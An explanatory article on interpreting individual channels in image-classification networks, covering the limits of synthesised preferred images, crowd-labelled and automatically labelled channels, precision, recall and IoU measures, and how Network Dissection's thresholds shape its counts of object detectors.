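$$\max_x \,\bigl|f'(x) - \hat f(x)\bigr| \;\geq\; \frac{f_{\max} - f_{\min}}{2}$$

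Two units can have the same preferred image and still respond very differently to other images. Suppose the image is a single pixel, and each unit's response goes from 0 for black to 1 for white without ever falling as the pixel gets brighter. The first unit's response stays close to 0 until the pixel is almost white, while the second's is close to 1 as soon as the pixel is slightly brighter than black. For a mid-grey pixel, the first gives almost 0 and the second almost 1. The preferred image is a white pixel for both, so any prediction for grey based on that image will be wrong by about 0.5 or more for at least one of them.

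The result above still holds if the reader knows in advance that *f* is a neural network, that training has fitted it to data, that it is made of straight pieces (as networks with ReLUs are), or that it never falls when a pixel gets brighter. Geirhos and colleagues prove similar results for functions that curve only upwards and for functions with a known limit on how fast they change. They also show that the reader can't reliably tell even whether *f*(*x*) is closer to the maximum or the minimum, unless the limit on the rate of change is low enough. The reader can predict the unit's response reliably if it is always the same or if it is a straight-line function of a single number.

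The images that produce a unit's highest and lowest responses don't fully show what it does, even when the unit is just a weighted sum of two pixels. Suppose one unit computes 0.9*a* + 0.1*b* and another computes 0.1*a* + 0.9*b*, where *a* and *b* are pixel values from 0 (black) to 1 (white). Both units give their lowest response, 0, to two black pixels and their highest, 1, to two white ones. But when *a* is white and *b* is black, the first unit gives 0.9 and the second gives 0.1.

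This last failure depends on how the search limits the image. Each pixel can rise to 1 regardless of the others, so both pixels end up white. With the fixed norm that Erhan and colleagues used, the first unit's preferred image would have *a* nine times as large as *b*, and the second unit's would have the reverse. A reader could recover the weights exactly from these images. For very simple units, a constraint can therefore make the image more informative, although this doesn't help with the one-pixel units above, whose responses are nonlinear.

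The theorem also describes the worst case. It shows that the prediction fails for some possible unit, but not that training produces such units, and it counts errors on every possible image, including static. People in the experiments did better than chance, so units in trained networks are evidently more predictable than this worst case. People's accuracy fell sharply at the 99th percentile, though, which suggests that the problem also arises in practice. Top photographs are extremes too, so readers who rely on them have much the same difficulty.

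### What the images are still good for

Geirhos and colleagues advise researchers to use synthesised images for exploring a network, not for confirming a claim about it. They also advise always combining the images with other evidence, such as photographs from the data set. Olah and colleagues similarly wrote in 2017 that feature visualisation alone would never give a completely satisfactory understanding.

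The experiments give some support to this use. In the first experiment by Borowski and colleagues, four of the ten participants chose correctly for one GoogLeNet channel with synthesised images, and nine did with photographs. For another channel, four chose correctly with photographs and nine with synthesised images. These figures are noisy, with only ten answers per channel, but they fit the idea that each kind of image sometimes shows something the other does not. However, simply mixing the two did not help on average, as the 67% for the mixed condition in the test with covered squares shows.

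A synthesised image may therefore be useful for suggesting something to check. For example, the images for the class "llama" that contained the mesh of a fence suggest testing, with photographs, whether the class score falls when the llama stands in an open field. This test doesn't require trusting the synthesised image. A researcher who looked only at the top images might never have thought to run it, since a fence looks like ordinary background in a photograph of a farm animal.

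## Do channels detect objects the network was never taught?

*Rich feature hierarchies for accurate object detection and semantic segmentation* (Girshick, Donahue and colleagues, 2013) narrowed down which part of a photograph excites a channel by showing the network pieces of photographs. Its system, R-CNN, finds objects by cutting about 2,000 candidate regions out of a photograph and running each one through AlexNet. To see what a channel had learned, Girshick and colleagues treated the channel itself as an object detector. They recorded its response to about 10 million regions, ranked the regions by response, removed any that largely overlapped a higher-scoring one, and looked at the top 16.

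They showed results for six of the 256 channels in pool5, the output of the last convolutional layer after max pooling, chosen to be representative. One channel responded to people, one to text, one to red blobs and one to shiny reflections. Another responded to both dog faces and arrays of dots. They concluded that the network combines a few channels tuned to particular classes with many others that jointly represent shape, texture, colour and material.

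This network learned from labels that name objects, including "person", so a channel that responds to people could be just an intermediate step towards predicting that label. Testing whether a network forms object detectors without being taught to requires training it on labels that don't name objects.

### Why scenes make a cleaner test

Zhou and colleagues tested this in 2014 with two networks that share AlexNet's architecture. One was trained on ImageNet's object categories and reached 57.4% top-1 accuracy. The other was trained on the scene labels of Places205, which never name an object, and reached 50.0%.

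Scenes also make it easier to tell whether a network has learned a part. People divide a face into eyes, nose and mouth because they have words for these, but a network could do as well with other pieces, such as a patch that covers half an eye and the bridge of the nose. The parts of a face always sit in nearly the same arrangement, so such a patch recurs in every face. If a channel responded to it, it would be hard to say whether the network had learned a part. The objects in a bedroom have names and can move independently. A lamp may stand on either side of the bed, or on a desk, so a patch containing half a lamp and half a bed is a poor clue. A scene network could still rely on textures or the general layout of the room, but if it learns objects instead, there is little doubt about what it has learned.

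Zhou and colleagues first checked that the scene network depends on objects. They took photographs in which people had outlined every object and repeatedly removed the object whose loss least lowered the correct scene's score, until the network gave a wrong answer. What remained just before that point was roughly the minimum the network needed to recognise the scene. The bed remained in 87% of the bedrooms, the wall in 28% and the window in 21%. Bookcases remained in 96% of the bookstores, and paintings in 81% of the art galleries. This shows that objects matter to the network as a whole, but not that any single channel responds to one.

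### How much of the image does a channel use?

To find out what a channel responds to, Zhou and colleagues needed to know which part of the photograph to look at. The receptive field calculated from the network's architecture is a poor guide because, for pool5, it is 195 pixels wide and covers most of the photograph.

Zhou et al. (2015) measured which region of an image each channel responds to. From 200,000 images, half of them scenes and half objects, they took those that excited a channel most. They made about 5,000 copies of each image, each with a random 11 × 11 pixel patch covering a different place, with the patches spaced 3 pixels apart. They ran the copies through the network and recorded how much each patch changed the channel's response, which gave a map of the parts of the image that affect it. They then centred each map on the position of the strongest response and averaged the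 maps.

These are the average widths in pixels:

| Layer | From the layout | Measured, scene network | Measured, ImageNet network |
|---|---|---|---|
| pool1 | 19 | 17.8 | 17.9 |
| pool2 | 67 | 37.4 | 36.7 |
| conv3 | 99 | 52.1 | 51.1 |
| conv4 | 131 | 60.0 | 60.4 |
| pool5 | 195 | 72.0 | 70.3 |

At pool5, the scene network's measured receptive field covers only about 14% of the area that the architecture allows. Field size also varies considerably across pool5 channels, with a standard deviation of 20 pixels.

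This is partly because central pixels have more routes to the output. Suppose three layers each add up three neighbouring values. The output is then a sum of seven pixels weighted 1, 3, 6, 7, 6, 3 and 1, so the middle pixel has seven times the influence of the outermost. With more layers, these weights approach a bell curve. *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2017) proves that the influence has this bell-shaped (Gaussian) form in many cases, and that the effective receptive field is only a fraction of the theoretical one. This agrees with what Zhou and colleagues measured.

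### Sixty images and a word

Using the measured receptive fields, Zhou and colleagues cut out the region of each photograph that excited a channel, then paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to name what the regions had in common. For each channel, a worker saw the 60 regions with the strongest responses, typed in their common theme and marked the images that didn't fit it. The worker also classified the theme as a simple element or colour, a texture or material, a surface such as road or grass, a part of an object, an object, or a scene. Three of the images shown were deliberately wrong, and workers could not submit their answers without marking them.

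The channel's precision is the share of image regions that fit the theme. If 50 of 60 regions show lamps, it is 83%. Around 60% of the channels in each layer had a precision above 75%, and Zhou and colleagues counted only these when they compared types of theme. In both networks, the early layers responded mostly to colours and simple elements and the later ones more to objects and scenes. The scene network had more object channels than the ImageNet network, even though only the latter was trained on object labels. The ImageNet network had more channels for object parts.

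Workers could use any word, which avoids the problem of a fixed vocabulary. But they chose the word after seeing the images, and a broad word makes high precision easier to achieve. Sixty regions with little in common except coming from city streets would score well as "street".

A little over half of the 256 channels in pool5 of the scene network detected objects, including 15 that responded to buildings, 9 to people and 6 to lamps. Each lamp channel responded most to a different kind of lamp, and the people channels differed in the size of the people or in what they were doing. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the other 115 channels may reflect incomplete learning, or may describe scenes by texture and parts in a way that complements the object detectors. In the ImageNet network, 15 channels responded to dogs and several more to parts of dogs.

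The scene network might have learned to detect buildings and lamps because it saw them often, or because they help to tell one scene from another. Zhou and colleagues compared these explanations on 8,220 photographs from the SUN data set, in which people had labelled every object. They counted how often each object appears, and for how many scene categories it is the most informative object. The number of channels that detect an object had a correlation of 0.54 with the first count and 0.84 with the second. The two counts can differ because some frequent objects, such as walls, hardly help to separate a bedroom from an office. The correlation of 0.84 is the best evidence in the study that the network learned these objects in order to recognise scenes. However, it is a correlation across object classes, so it doesn't show that any one lamp channel helps the network to recognise bedrooms.

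### What the strongest responses leave out

A few months earlier, Agrawal, Girshick and Malik (2014), in *Analyzing the Performance of Multilayer Neural Networks for Object Recognition*, had pointed out that a channel's top images are incomplete evidence of what it detects. If its ten strongest responses are all to cats, we still don't know how it responds to other cats. They borrowed the term "grandmother cell" from neuroscience, where it means a hypothetical neuron that fires only at the sight of one's grandmother. A grandmother cell for cats would need both high precision, meaning that nearly everything that strongly excites it is a cat, and high recall, meaning that nearly every cat strongly excites it.

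Average precision combines precision and recall. One goes down the list of images from strongest to weakest response, notes at each cat what share of the images so far are cats, and averages these shares. If there are four cats and a channel ranks them 1 to 4, its average precision is 1. If another channel ranks them 1, 2, 50 and 100, the shares are 1, 1, 0.06 and 0.04, and its average precision is about 0.53. The two strongest images are cats for both channels, so those images alone would not show the difference.

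Agrawal and colleagues computed this for the 256 channels of AlexNet's last convolutional layer, using labelled objects from the 20 PASCAL classes. They found channels resembling grandmother cells for only a few classes, such as bicycles, people, cars and cats. For most classes, precision fell steeply once a channel had to detect even a modest share of the objects.

Agrawal and colleagues then asked how many channels it takes to recognise a class. For each class, they trained a simple classifier on all 256 channels, ranked the channels by the size of their weights, and trained new classifiers on only the top few. One channel was enough to reach half of the full performance for "person", and two were enough for "cat" and "dog", but "sofa" took 25. To reach 90% of the full performance, "person" needed 15 channels, most classes needed 30 or more, and "cow" and "sofa" needed 100. They concluded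 that the network represents most classes with a distributed code, in which several channels have to respond together.

This can be reconciled with the results from the scene network, where Zhou and colleagues also found buildings spread over 15 channels. A channel that responds only to one kind of lamp has low recall for "lamp", since it misses the other kinds, but it may have high recall for "table lamp". Whether it counts as a detector then depends on the word used to test it. Low recall for a broad word is therefore weak evidence against a channel being a detector if a narrower word fits. The channel for dog faces and dot arrays is a harder case, because no narrower word would cover both.

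### Three counts for the same parts

Gonzalez-Garcia, Modolo and Ferrari (2016), in *Do semantic parts emerge in Convolutional Neural Networks?*, asked a similar question about parts of objects, such as wheels, heads and tails. They used an AlexNet that others had retrained to detect objects, and photographs in which people had outlined 105 parts from 16 object classes.

They counted each peak in a channel's activation map as a detection of the part. Since the receptive field is much larger than a part such as an ear, they also trained a small model for each channel and part to move and resize the box around the peak. A detection was correct if the box and the labelled part had an intersection over union of at least 0.4, meaning the area they share is at least 40% of the area they cover together. To favour the network, they showed it the object without most of its background, used photographs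 it had trained on, and searched for the combination of channels that detected each part best.

The number of parts that "emerge" in the last convolutional layer depends on how one counts:

| Criterion | Which errors count | Parts out of 105 |
|---|---|---|
| The best combination of channels has an average precision above 30% | Misses and false alarms | 34 |
| People see the same part in at least 7 of a channel's 10 top images for that object class | Errors among the strongest responses only | 59 |
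| The best combination finds more than half of the examples | Misses only | 71 |

Channels therefore detect many parts, but also respond to much else. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues suspect that looking at a few strong responses led Zeiler and Fergus to think that channels correspond to parts.

Combining channels improved detection of some parts but not others. The best single channel for a cow's head had an average precision of 24.6%, and a combination of 34 channels reached 41.7%. For a person's head, one channel reached 58.2% and no combination did better. Averaged over all 105 parts, average precision was 19.0% for the best single channel and 24.2% for the best combination. Using all 256 channels at once gave only 9.2%, because irrelevant channels added false alarms.

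When people judged the channels one object class at a time, on average 7% responded consistently to a part of that object. Another 3% responded to background such as grass, and 10% to other things, mostly colours and textures. These figures are hard to compare with the 60% that Zhou and colleagues found. A channel for dog heads counts as a failure when people judge its responses to cars, whereas Zhou's crowd workers saw each channel's strongest responses to any image. One channel responded to wheels in photographs of cars, legs in photographs of cows and paws in photographs of cats. Although no single word describes what it detects, it would count as a part channel for all three classes.

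The same study found fewer parts in the scene network, where the best combinations in the last convolutional layer had a mean average precision of 18.1%, compared with 23.2% for the network trained on ImageNet. This fits the crowd workers' labels, in which the scene network had more channels for whole objects and the ImageNet network had more for parts.

### A butterfly detector that misses most butterflies

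The most severe verdict came from Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*. They ran about 1.3 million ImageNet photographs through AlexNet, kept the 721,536 that it classified correctly, and applied several measures of selectivity to the same units. Two of the measures were in common use. One was a version of the precision that Zhou and colleagues had used, namely the largest share of a unit's 60 strongest images that belongs to a single class. The other, class-conditional mean activation selectivity (CCMAS), compares the average response to a class, μ<sub>A</sub>, with the average response to everything else, μ<sub>¬A</sub>:

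$$\text{CCMAS} = \frac{\mu_A - \mu_{\neg A}}{\mu_A + \mu_{\neg A}}$$

One weakness of this measure is that a unit responding to a single butterfly photograph and nothing else gets the maximum score of 1, because μ<sub>¬A</sub> is zero.

They added measures from signal detection theory. Recall at perfect precision is the share of a class's images that excite the unit more than any image from another class does. Maximum informedness is the highest value of recall + specificity − 1 across all thresholds, where specificity is the share of images from other classes that stay below the threshold.

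One unit in the first fully connected layer shows how far the measures disagree. Its class is the Monarch butterfly, with 1,241 photographs:

| Measure | Score |
|---|---|
| Precision among the 60 strongest images | 0.98 |
| CCMAS | 0.92 |
| Maximum informedness | 0.82 |
| Share of all Monarchs among the 60 strongest images | 0.05 |

One hidden unit that Gale and colleagues examined counts as a butterfly detector by the 75% criterion, since 59 of its 60 strongest images are Monarchs. But 1,182 Monarch images fall below the activation threshold that selects those 60, and 72 of them produce no response. Lowering the threshold to the point of maximum informedness includes most of the Monarchs, but about 99% of the images above it then show something else. None of the hidden units they examined had a recall at perfect precision above 0.08. They concluded that such networks do not learn object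 detectors in their hidden layers.

The 99% figure needs some care, because only about one photograph in 580 shows a Monarch. If a unit responded to 95% of Monarchs and only 5% of other images, about 97% of its responses would still be false alarms, roughly 36,000 against 1,200 hits. A single unusual or mislabelled photograph can sharply lower recall at perfect precision, although Gale and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they allowed 5% of errors. The low recall among the most strongly activating images is better evidence, because the rarity of Monarchs doesn't explain it.

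Counting by ImageNet class is also a harsher test than asking crowd workers, because ImageNet's categories are narrow and separate dogs by breed. If a channel's 60 strongest images showed dogs of 20 breeds, three of each, a crowd worker would write "dog" and the precision would be 100%, but by class it would be 5%. Much of the selectivity that Zhou and colleagues found could disappear under the stricter count, even if neither team made a mistake.

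Gale and colleagues avoided this problem in one test by merging three classes of bus. They chose channels from VGG-16 and GoogLeNet that Network Dissection, an automatic labelling method, had named bus detectors. One VGG-16 channel, trained on scenes, responded to 99% of the buses, with an average response of 158, compared with 15 for other images. Of its 100 strongest images, 53 showed buses. Buses made up only 0.3% of the test images, so this is nearly 180 times the proportion expected by chance, and the channel is clearly related to buses. But the top 100 images leave out 247 of the 300 buses, and counting every response above zero includes about 49,000 other images as well as 297 buses.

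They also showed people images synthesised for each unit with the generator from *Plug & Play Generative Networks*, and asked whether the images had an object, animal or place in common. At least 80% of participants said yes for 59% of the class outputs, but for only 4% of units in the last convolutional layer and 3% in the first fully connected layer. The question excluded colours, shapes and textures, so a unit for fur would count as a "no". Even when people agreed on an object for a unit in the last convolutional layer, it matched the class of the photograph that most strongly activated the unit only about a third of the time.

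Gale and colleagues admit that what counts as an object detector is partly a matter of definition. One standard they consider reasonable is that, at some threshold, a unit responds to more than half of the category and more often to its members than to anything else. A detector could make mistakes under this standard, but a unit that responded to only 5% of butterflies would not count as a butterfly detector.

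The word a channel gets also depends on whether the score counts misses as well as strong responses. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) gives the example of a neuron that responds to every cat and dog and to nothing else. If the score is the share of the neuron's responses that a word covers, "pet" and "animal" both score perfectly. "Animal" loses its perfect score only if the score also counts the animals the neuron doesn't respond to. Intersection over union does this by dividing the number of images that the word and the responses share by the number that either one covers, so only "pet" scores 1.

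## How does Network Dissection give a channel a name?

A person can name a channel after looking at 60 image regions, but this takes too long for a network such as ResNet-152, whose last convolutional layer alone has 2,048 channels. Bau and colleagues therefore automated the task, using photographs in which people had already marked where things such as lamps, wheels and grass appear. Their method, Network Dissection, measures how well the areas where a channel responds most strongly match the areas marked for each kind of thing. If the best match is with lamps, and it is good enough, the method names the channel "lamp".

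In computer vision, segmentation means marking every pixel that belongs to a category. Network Dissection treats each channel as a segmentation program for every concept in turn, although nobody trained the channel for this. People have to label the photographs only once, and then Bau and colleagues' published code takes about 40 minutes to name the 256 channels in AlexNet's last convolutional layer.

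### The labelled photographs

The photographs form a data set with the name Broden, short for Broadly and Densely Labeled Dataset. In a conference talk, Bau and colleagues gave its size as 63,305 images. They combined five existing data sets whose makers had labelled different things, and added colours:

| Category | Concepts | Average images per concept | Where the labels come from |
|---|---|---|---|
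| Object | 584 | 491 | ADE and Pascal-Context |
| Scene | 468 | 38 | ADE |
| Part | 234 | 854 | ADE and Pascal-Part |
| Texture | 47 | 140 | Describable Textures Dataset |
| Material | 32 | 1,703 | OpenSurfaces |
| Colour | 11 | 59,250 | A program |

Scene and texture labels apply to a whole photograph, while other labels mark individual pixels. The program assigns colour labels by looking up each pixel in a table that gives the most probable of eleven colour names. Other researchers had derived these probabilities from Google Images.

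The five data sets sometimes use different words for the same thing, so Bau and colleagues merged the labels until each one stood for a single English word. They ignored position words such as "left" and "top", and excluded 29 synonyms that were too general, such as "machine" for "car". They kept only labels with at least ten images. One pixel can have several labels, so a pixel on the left front leg of a black cat is labelled "cat", "leg" and "black".

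Bau and colleagues report 1,197 concepts, but the numbers in the table add up to 1,376, probably because the table counts some words more than once. A door, for example, could be an object in a room or a part of a car. The published code assigns each label the category where it has the greatest coverage as its main one, and this step would be unnecessary if no label belonged to two categories.

### From an activation map to a word

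The program repeats these steps for each channel *k*:

1. Run every Broden image *x* through the network and record the channel's activation map *A<sub>k</sub>*(*x*).
2. Find the threshold *T<sub>k</sub>* that only 0.5% of all the numbers in these maps exceed.
3. Enlarge each map to the size of the labelled image.
4. Mark every pixel where the enlarged map reaches at least *T<sub>k</sub>*. These pixels are the channel's mask, *M<sub>k</sub>*(*x*).
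5. For every concept *c*, compare the masks with the labelled pixels *L<sub>c</sub>*(*x*) and compute the intersection over union (IoU).
6. Keep the concept with the highest IoU. If this IoU is above 0.04, the channel counts as a detector for that concept.

In AlexNet's last convolutional layer, each map has 13 × 13 numbers, so one channel produces about 10.7 million numbers across Broden. About 53,000 of them exceed the threshold, which is less than one per image on average, though a channel that responds to lamps should have many in photographs of living rooms and none in most others.

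Each channel needs its own threshold because channels respond on different scales. Every channel therefore marks about the same share of the pixels, even one that responds to nothing a person could name. The mask shows only where a channel responds most strongly, so Network Dissection uses the IoU to test whether those places have anything in common.

To enlarge a map, the program puts each number at the centre of its receptive field and fills the gaps with weighted averages of the nearest numbers. In this layer, neighbouring numbers lie 16 pixels apart in the image. If one is 10, the next is 2 and the threshold is 6, the mask ends halfway between them, 8 pixels from the first. An outline this coarse cannot follow a thin lamp stand. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017), a longer account of the same work, adds that a channel may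 respond to something away from the centre of its receptive field, which would shift the mask by a few pixels.

The formula for the IoU is

$$\text{IoU}_{k,c} = \frac{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cap L_c(x)|}{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cup L_c(x)|}$$

The vertical bars count pixels. The program sums the shared pixels and the combined pixels over all the images before dividing, which gives a different result from averaging the IoUs of single images. Suppose a channel's mask exactly covers a 100-pixel lamp in one photograph and misses a 900-pixel lamp in another. The IoUs are 1 and 0, which average 0.5, but the formula gives 100/1,000 = 0.1. Large examples therefore count for more than small ones, and every missed example lowers the score.

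The sums include only images with at least one label from the same category as *c*. Texture photographs have no object labels, so without this rule, a channel's response to an unlabelled lamp in one of them would wrongly count as an error. But the rule also means that responses to texture photographs never count against an object label, and responses to street photographs never count against a texture label.

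### Lamps and walls

Suppose a channel's mask covers 500 pixels across the scored images. The label "lamp" covers 2,000 pixels, and 300 of these are in the mask. Together, the mask and the label cover 500 + 2,000 − 300 = 2,200 pixels, so the IoU is 300/2,200 = 0.136. If no other concept scores higher, the channel is a lamp detector. Lamps fill 60% of its mask, but the mask covers only 15% of all lamp pixels. Even if all 500 mask pixels showed lamps, the IoU would be only 500/2,000 = 0.25, because the mask is much smaller than the label.

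A channel that responds only to walls gets a much lower IoU. If the label "wall" covers 30,000 pixels, the mask can overlap at most 500 of them, so the IoU can't exceed 500/30,000 = 0.017. The channel gets no name, even though every pixel in its mask shows a wall.

The general limits follow from the definition of IoU and are not results from the paper. If the mask covers 0.5% of the scored pixels and the concept covers a larger share *p*, the highest possible IoU is 0.005/*p*, reached when the concept contains the whole mask. This is above 0.04 only if *p* is below 0.125, so a channel cannot be named after a concept that covers 12.5% or more of the scored pixels. If the concept is smaller than the mask, the highest possible IoU is *p*/0.005, which rules out concepts that cover 0.02% of the pixels or less.

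Between these limits, the overlap that a channel needs depends on the size of the concept. If the concept is exactly as large as the mask and they share a fraction *s* of their pixels, the IoU is

$$\frac{s}{2-s} > 0.04 \quad\Rightarrow\quad s > \frac{0.08}{1.04} \approx 0.077$$

An overlap of about 8% is therefore enough. The same calculation for other sizes, again with 100,000 scored pixels and a mask of 500, gives these figures:

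| Pixels with the label | Highest possible IoU | Shared pixels needed to pass | Shared pixels expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.20 | 24 | 0.5 |
| 500 | 1.00 | 39 | 2.5 |
| 2,000 | 0.25 | 97 | 10 |
| 10,000 | 0.05 | 404 | 50 |
| 30,000 | 0.017 | Cannot pass | 150 |

A channel can get the name of the 500-pixel concept with 39 pixels of its mask on the concept and 461 elsewhere. This is about 15 times the overlap expected from a randomly placed mask, so the name carries some information about the channel. But a reader who sees the name "lamp" will probably expect more than 8% of the channel's strongest responses to be on lamps. For a concept of 10,000 pixels, 81% of the mask has to lie on it. The cut-off is lenient for small concepts and strict for large ones, so an IoU of 0.05 means something different for "sky" than for "flower". Bau and colleagues describe the IoU as comparable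 across networks, which is a weaker claim than comparability across concepts, since every network is tested on the same labels.

These limits apply when the mask covers 0.5% of the scored pixels, but the actual share depends on the category. For colours it is close to 0.5%, because almost every pixel in Broden has a colour label. The eleven colours cover 9.1% of the pixels each on average, so an average colour can reach an IoU of at most about 0.055. A channel that responded perfectly to a colour covering 15% of the pixels would miss the IoU threshold. Texture photographs make up only about a tenth of Broden. If all of a channel's strongest responses fell on them, its mask would cover almost 5% of the pixels scored for textures, and there would be no upper limit on the size of a concept.

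### The names in one layer

A results page from MIT CSAIL, where Bau and colleagues worked, lists Network Dissection's best label for each of the 256 channels in the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained on Places. Ninety-nine channels pass the cut-off, and their labels cover 61 different concepts. The label is an object for 51 of these channels, a texture for 36, a scene for five, a part for four, a material for two and a colour for one. "Tree" is the most common label, with six channels, followed by "grass" and "grid" with five each.

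Most of the scores are low. The best channel, a car detector, has an IoU of 0.19, and only 17 of the 99 reach 0.10. The 30 channels that Bau and colleagues chose as examples for their project page, from three larger networks, have higher scores, but these range only from about 0.06 to 0.29. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues required an IoU of 0.4 to accept a detection of an object part, but they were comparing two boxes around one part in one photograph, which is easier than matching a mask of fixed size to every example in a data set. So a score of 0.19 is better than it looks, but it still means that the mask and label share only 19% of their combined area.

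None of the 256 channels has "wall" as its best label, even below the cut-off, although walls appear in most indoor photographs. We would expect this from the arithmetic if walls cover a large share of the labelled pixels. Or the network may never have formed a wall channel, because walls do little to tell one kind of room from another. The scores can't show which explanation is right. "Sky" is the best label for three channels, and the highest-scoring of them falls just short of the cut-off. If sky covered a tenth of the scored pixels, even a channel that responded only to sky could not score above 0.05.

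The colours fit the same pattern. One channel counts as a detector for red, which is rarely the main colour of a photograph. Eight other channels have a colour as their best label, but none scores above about 0.03.

### What happens at other thresholds

The method has two thresholds. The first, 0.5%, sets the size of the mask, and the second, 0.04, is the IoU a channel must exceed to count as a detector. Bau and colleagues defend the second by reporting that changing it alters the number of detectors in every network but leaves the networks in the same order. This is a reasonable defence of the comparisons between networks, which were their main use for the counts.

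The order of the networks does not support the counts of detectors. On the MIT CSAIL page, a cut-off of 0.025 would make 171 of the 256 channels detectors, and one of 0.095 would make only 17. Depending on the cut-off, one could report that two thirds, two fifths or one in fifteen of the channels in this layer detect a concept. Ten channels, including the best one for "lamp", have scores that round to 0.04 but fall below the 0.04 cut-off. The order also does not show whether a particular channel deserves its name.

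The mask size matters more for the names, because changing it can change a channel's name. Zhou, Bau and colleagues varied it from 0.25% to 4% of the activations for AlexNet's last convolutional layer. Smaller masks gave fewer object labels because they missed some objects. Larger masks shifted the labels towards colours, textures and large regions. At 0.5%, one channel was a painting detector and another a horse detector, but with larger masks the best label for both was "brown".

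Some of this shift follows from the arithmetic. A concept can pass only if its share of the pixels is no more than the mask's share divided by 0.04. That limit is 6.25% of the pixels for a mask of 0.25%, and 25% for a mask of 1%. With a mask of 4% there is no limit, so common colours can pass. But the two channels probably respond weakly to brown things in general and strongly to paintings or horses. Zhou, Bau and colleagues chose the small mask to reveal this more specific preference. The name is best read as a description of only the strongest 0.5% of a channel's responses.

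There is no single right mask size. *dissect_all.sh*, a script from a later version of the code, uses a mask of 1% with the same IoU cut-off of 0.04. This raises the largest concept that can pass from 12.5% to 25% of the pixels, which would still exclude the wall in the example above.

### Do people accept the names?

Bau and colleagues checked their labels with raters on Amazon Mechanical Turk, using an AlexNet trained on Places205. For comparison, they took human descriptions from the earlier study of the scene network by Zhou, Khosla and colleagues. In that study, three people each wrote a short phrase for a channel after seeing its top image patches, and rated their confidence. The most common phrase became the channel's description, or, if all three disagreed, the phrase with the highest confidence rating.

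Raters first judged whether each human description was valid, and only channels with a valid description went on to the comparison of human and automatic labels. For each of these channels, raters saw 15 images with the most strongly activating patches highlighted and voted on whether a given word or phrase described most of the patches. They saw the human and automatic labels in random order, without knowing which were which.

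| Layer | Channels with a valid human description | Human labels accepted | Automatic labels accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| conv1 | 57 of 96 | 82% | 37% |
| conv2 | 126 of 256 | 76% | 56% |
| conv3 | 247 of 384 | 83% | 54% |
| conv4 | 258 of 384 | 82% | 59% |
| conv5 | 194 of 256 | 91% | 71% |

Bau and colleagues call the automatic labels comparable to human ones at the highest layer, although the human labels scored 20 percentage points higher. The design favoured the human labels, because raters had already approved a human description for every channel in the comparison, while the automatic labels had passed no such test. The comparison also covered 194 channels at conv5, about twice as many as the 99 that pass the method's IoU cut-off of 0.04 on the MIT CSAIL page. If a similar share passed here, many of the automatic labels that the raters saw were below the cut-off.

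At conv5, raters accepted 86% of the automatic labels and 81% of the human ones for scenes. The figures were 75% and 90% for objects, and 39% and 96% for textures. The comparison included only 23 texture channels, so the exact percentages for textures are uncertain, but the gap is very large. This gap matters because textures account for 36 of the 99 names on the MIT CSAIL page.

One channel in the fourth layer suggests why texture names go wrong. People described it as a window detector, but the program named it "chequered". A grid of window panes looks much like a chequered pattern, and the scoring rules favour the texture label. That label covers the whole photograph, so the channel's mask overlaps with it wherever the mask falls, whereas in a street photograph the mask has to match the outlines of the windows. Street photographs also have no texture labels, so the channel's responses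 to windows there don't lower its score for "chequered".

Raters saw only the patches that activated a channel most, so their check, like any judgement from top images, could not show how the channel responded to other images. They would probably have approved the label "Monarch butterfly" for the unit that Gale and colleagues examined. The IoU is stricter in this respect because it also counts examples of the concept that the channel misses.

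### Words that Broden lacks

Bau and colleagues attribute the low figure at conv1 to Broden's vocabulary. Many channels there respond to simple patterns, such as edges at a certain angle, for which Broden has no labels. Its 11 colours and 47 textures described only a minority of the channels.

The same problem occurs in higher layers. Zhou, Bau and colleagues mention that a channel could detect the corner of a room, which is hard to name and missing from Broden. A channel may also detect something narrower than any available label, and their example is the leg of a wooden stool. A channel that responds only to such legs will have a low IoU with "chair", because it misses the seats, the backs and most chairs entirely.

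A channel can also get a wrong name when the right word is missing from the list of labels, because the best of the remaining labels may still pass the threshold. People described another channel in the fourth layer as responding to horizontal lines, but the program chose "crosswalk". Someone who knew only that name would not expect the channel to respond to a window blind, though its top images would probably suggest it.

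The number of detectors also depends partly on how many labels the researchers supplied. Each label added to the same photographs would give every channel another chance to pass the IoU threshold of 0.04. As long as the new label fell in a category already labelled in those photographs, a channel's highest IoU could only rise or stay the same.

Adding words to the list of concepts would not help with a channel that responds to two unrelated things, such as the one Girshick and colleagues found for dog faces and arrays of dots. Bau and colleagues keep only the highest-scoring concept for each channel, even if several pass the cut-off. The method also tests each channel separately, so it can't recognise a concept that several channels represent together.

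*Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Network* (2020), a later paper by the same team at MIT CSAIL, compares channels with the output of a segmentation network, which has learned to label pixels with objects, parts, materials and colours. The researchers can then use photographs that nobody has labelled by hand, including new photographs of the scenes that the network under study was trained on. But the segmentation network can only mark the classes it has learned, so the vocabulary is still fixed in advance, and its mistakes affect the channels' scores.

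## What did Network Dissection find when it compared networks?

Once a program can name channels, it can also compare whole networks. Bau and colleagues score a layer by its number of unique detectors, meaning the number of distinct concepts with at least one detector in the layer. Ten channels named "grass" add only one to this score.

Counting detector channels instead of distinct concepts would give high scores to networks that have learned very little. MIT CSAIL's results page for the fourth layer of an AlexNet stopped after 1,108 training steps lists 166 detectors among 384 channels. These detectors cover 20 concepts, and at least 19 of the detectors are named "grass". The fifth layer of the fully trained network has 99 detectors, which cover 61 concepts.

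An untrained network also scores above zero. MIT CSAIL found 55 detectors for ten concepts in the third layer after nine iterations, when the weights were still almost random. Many were named "chequered", and two matched "sky" with an IoU of 0.09. Sky is a large, even, bright area, so a filter probably doesn't need training to pick it out. A layer with detectors for a dozen concepts may therefore not have learned any of them.

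### From colours to objects

In AlexNet, the early layers respond mostly to colours and textures and the later ones to objects and parts. Zhou, Bau and colleagues counted the channels of each type among those in the Places network for which raters had approved a human description:

| Layer | Channels with a valid description | Colour or texture | Part, object or scene |
|---|---|---|---|
| conv1 | 57 | 55 (96%) | 2 (4%) |
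| conv2 | 126 | 98 (78%) | 26 (21%) |
| conv3 | 247 | 108 (44%) | 137 (55%) |
| conv4 | 258 | 91 (35%) | 158 (61%) |
| conv5 | 194 | 35 (18%) | 151 (78%) |

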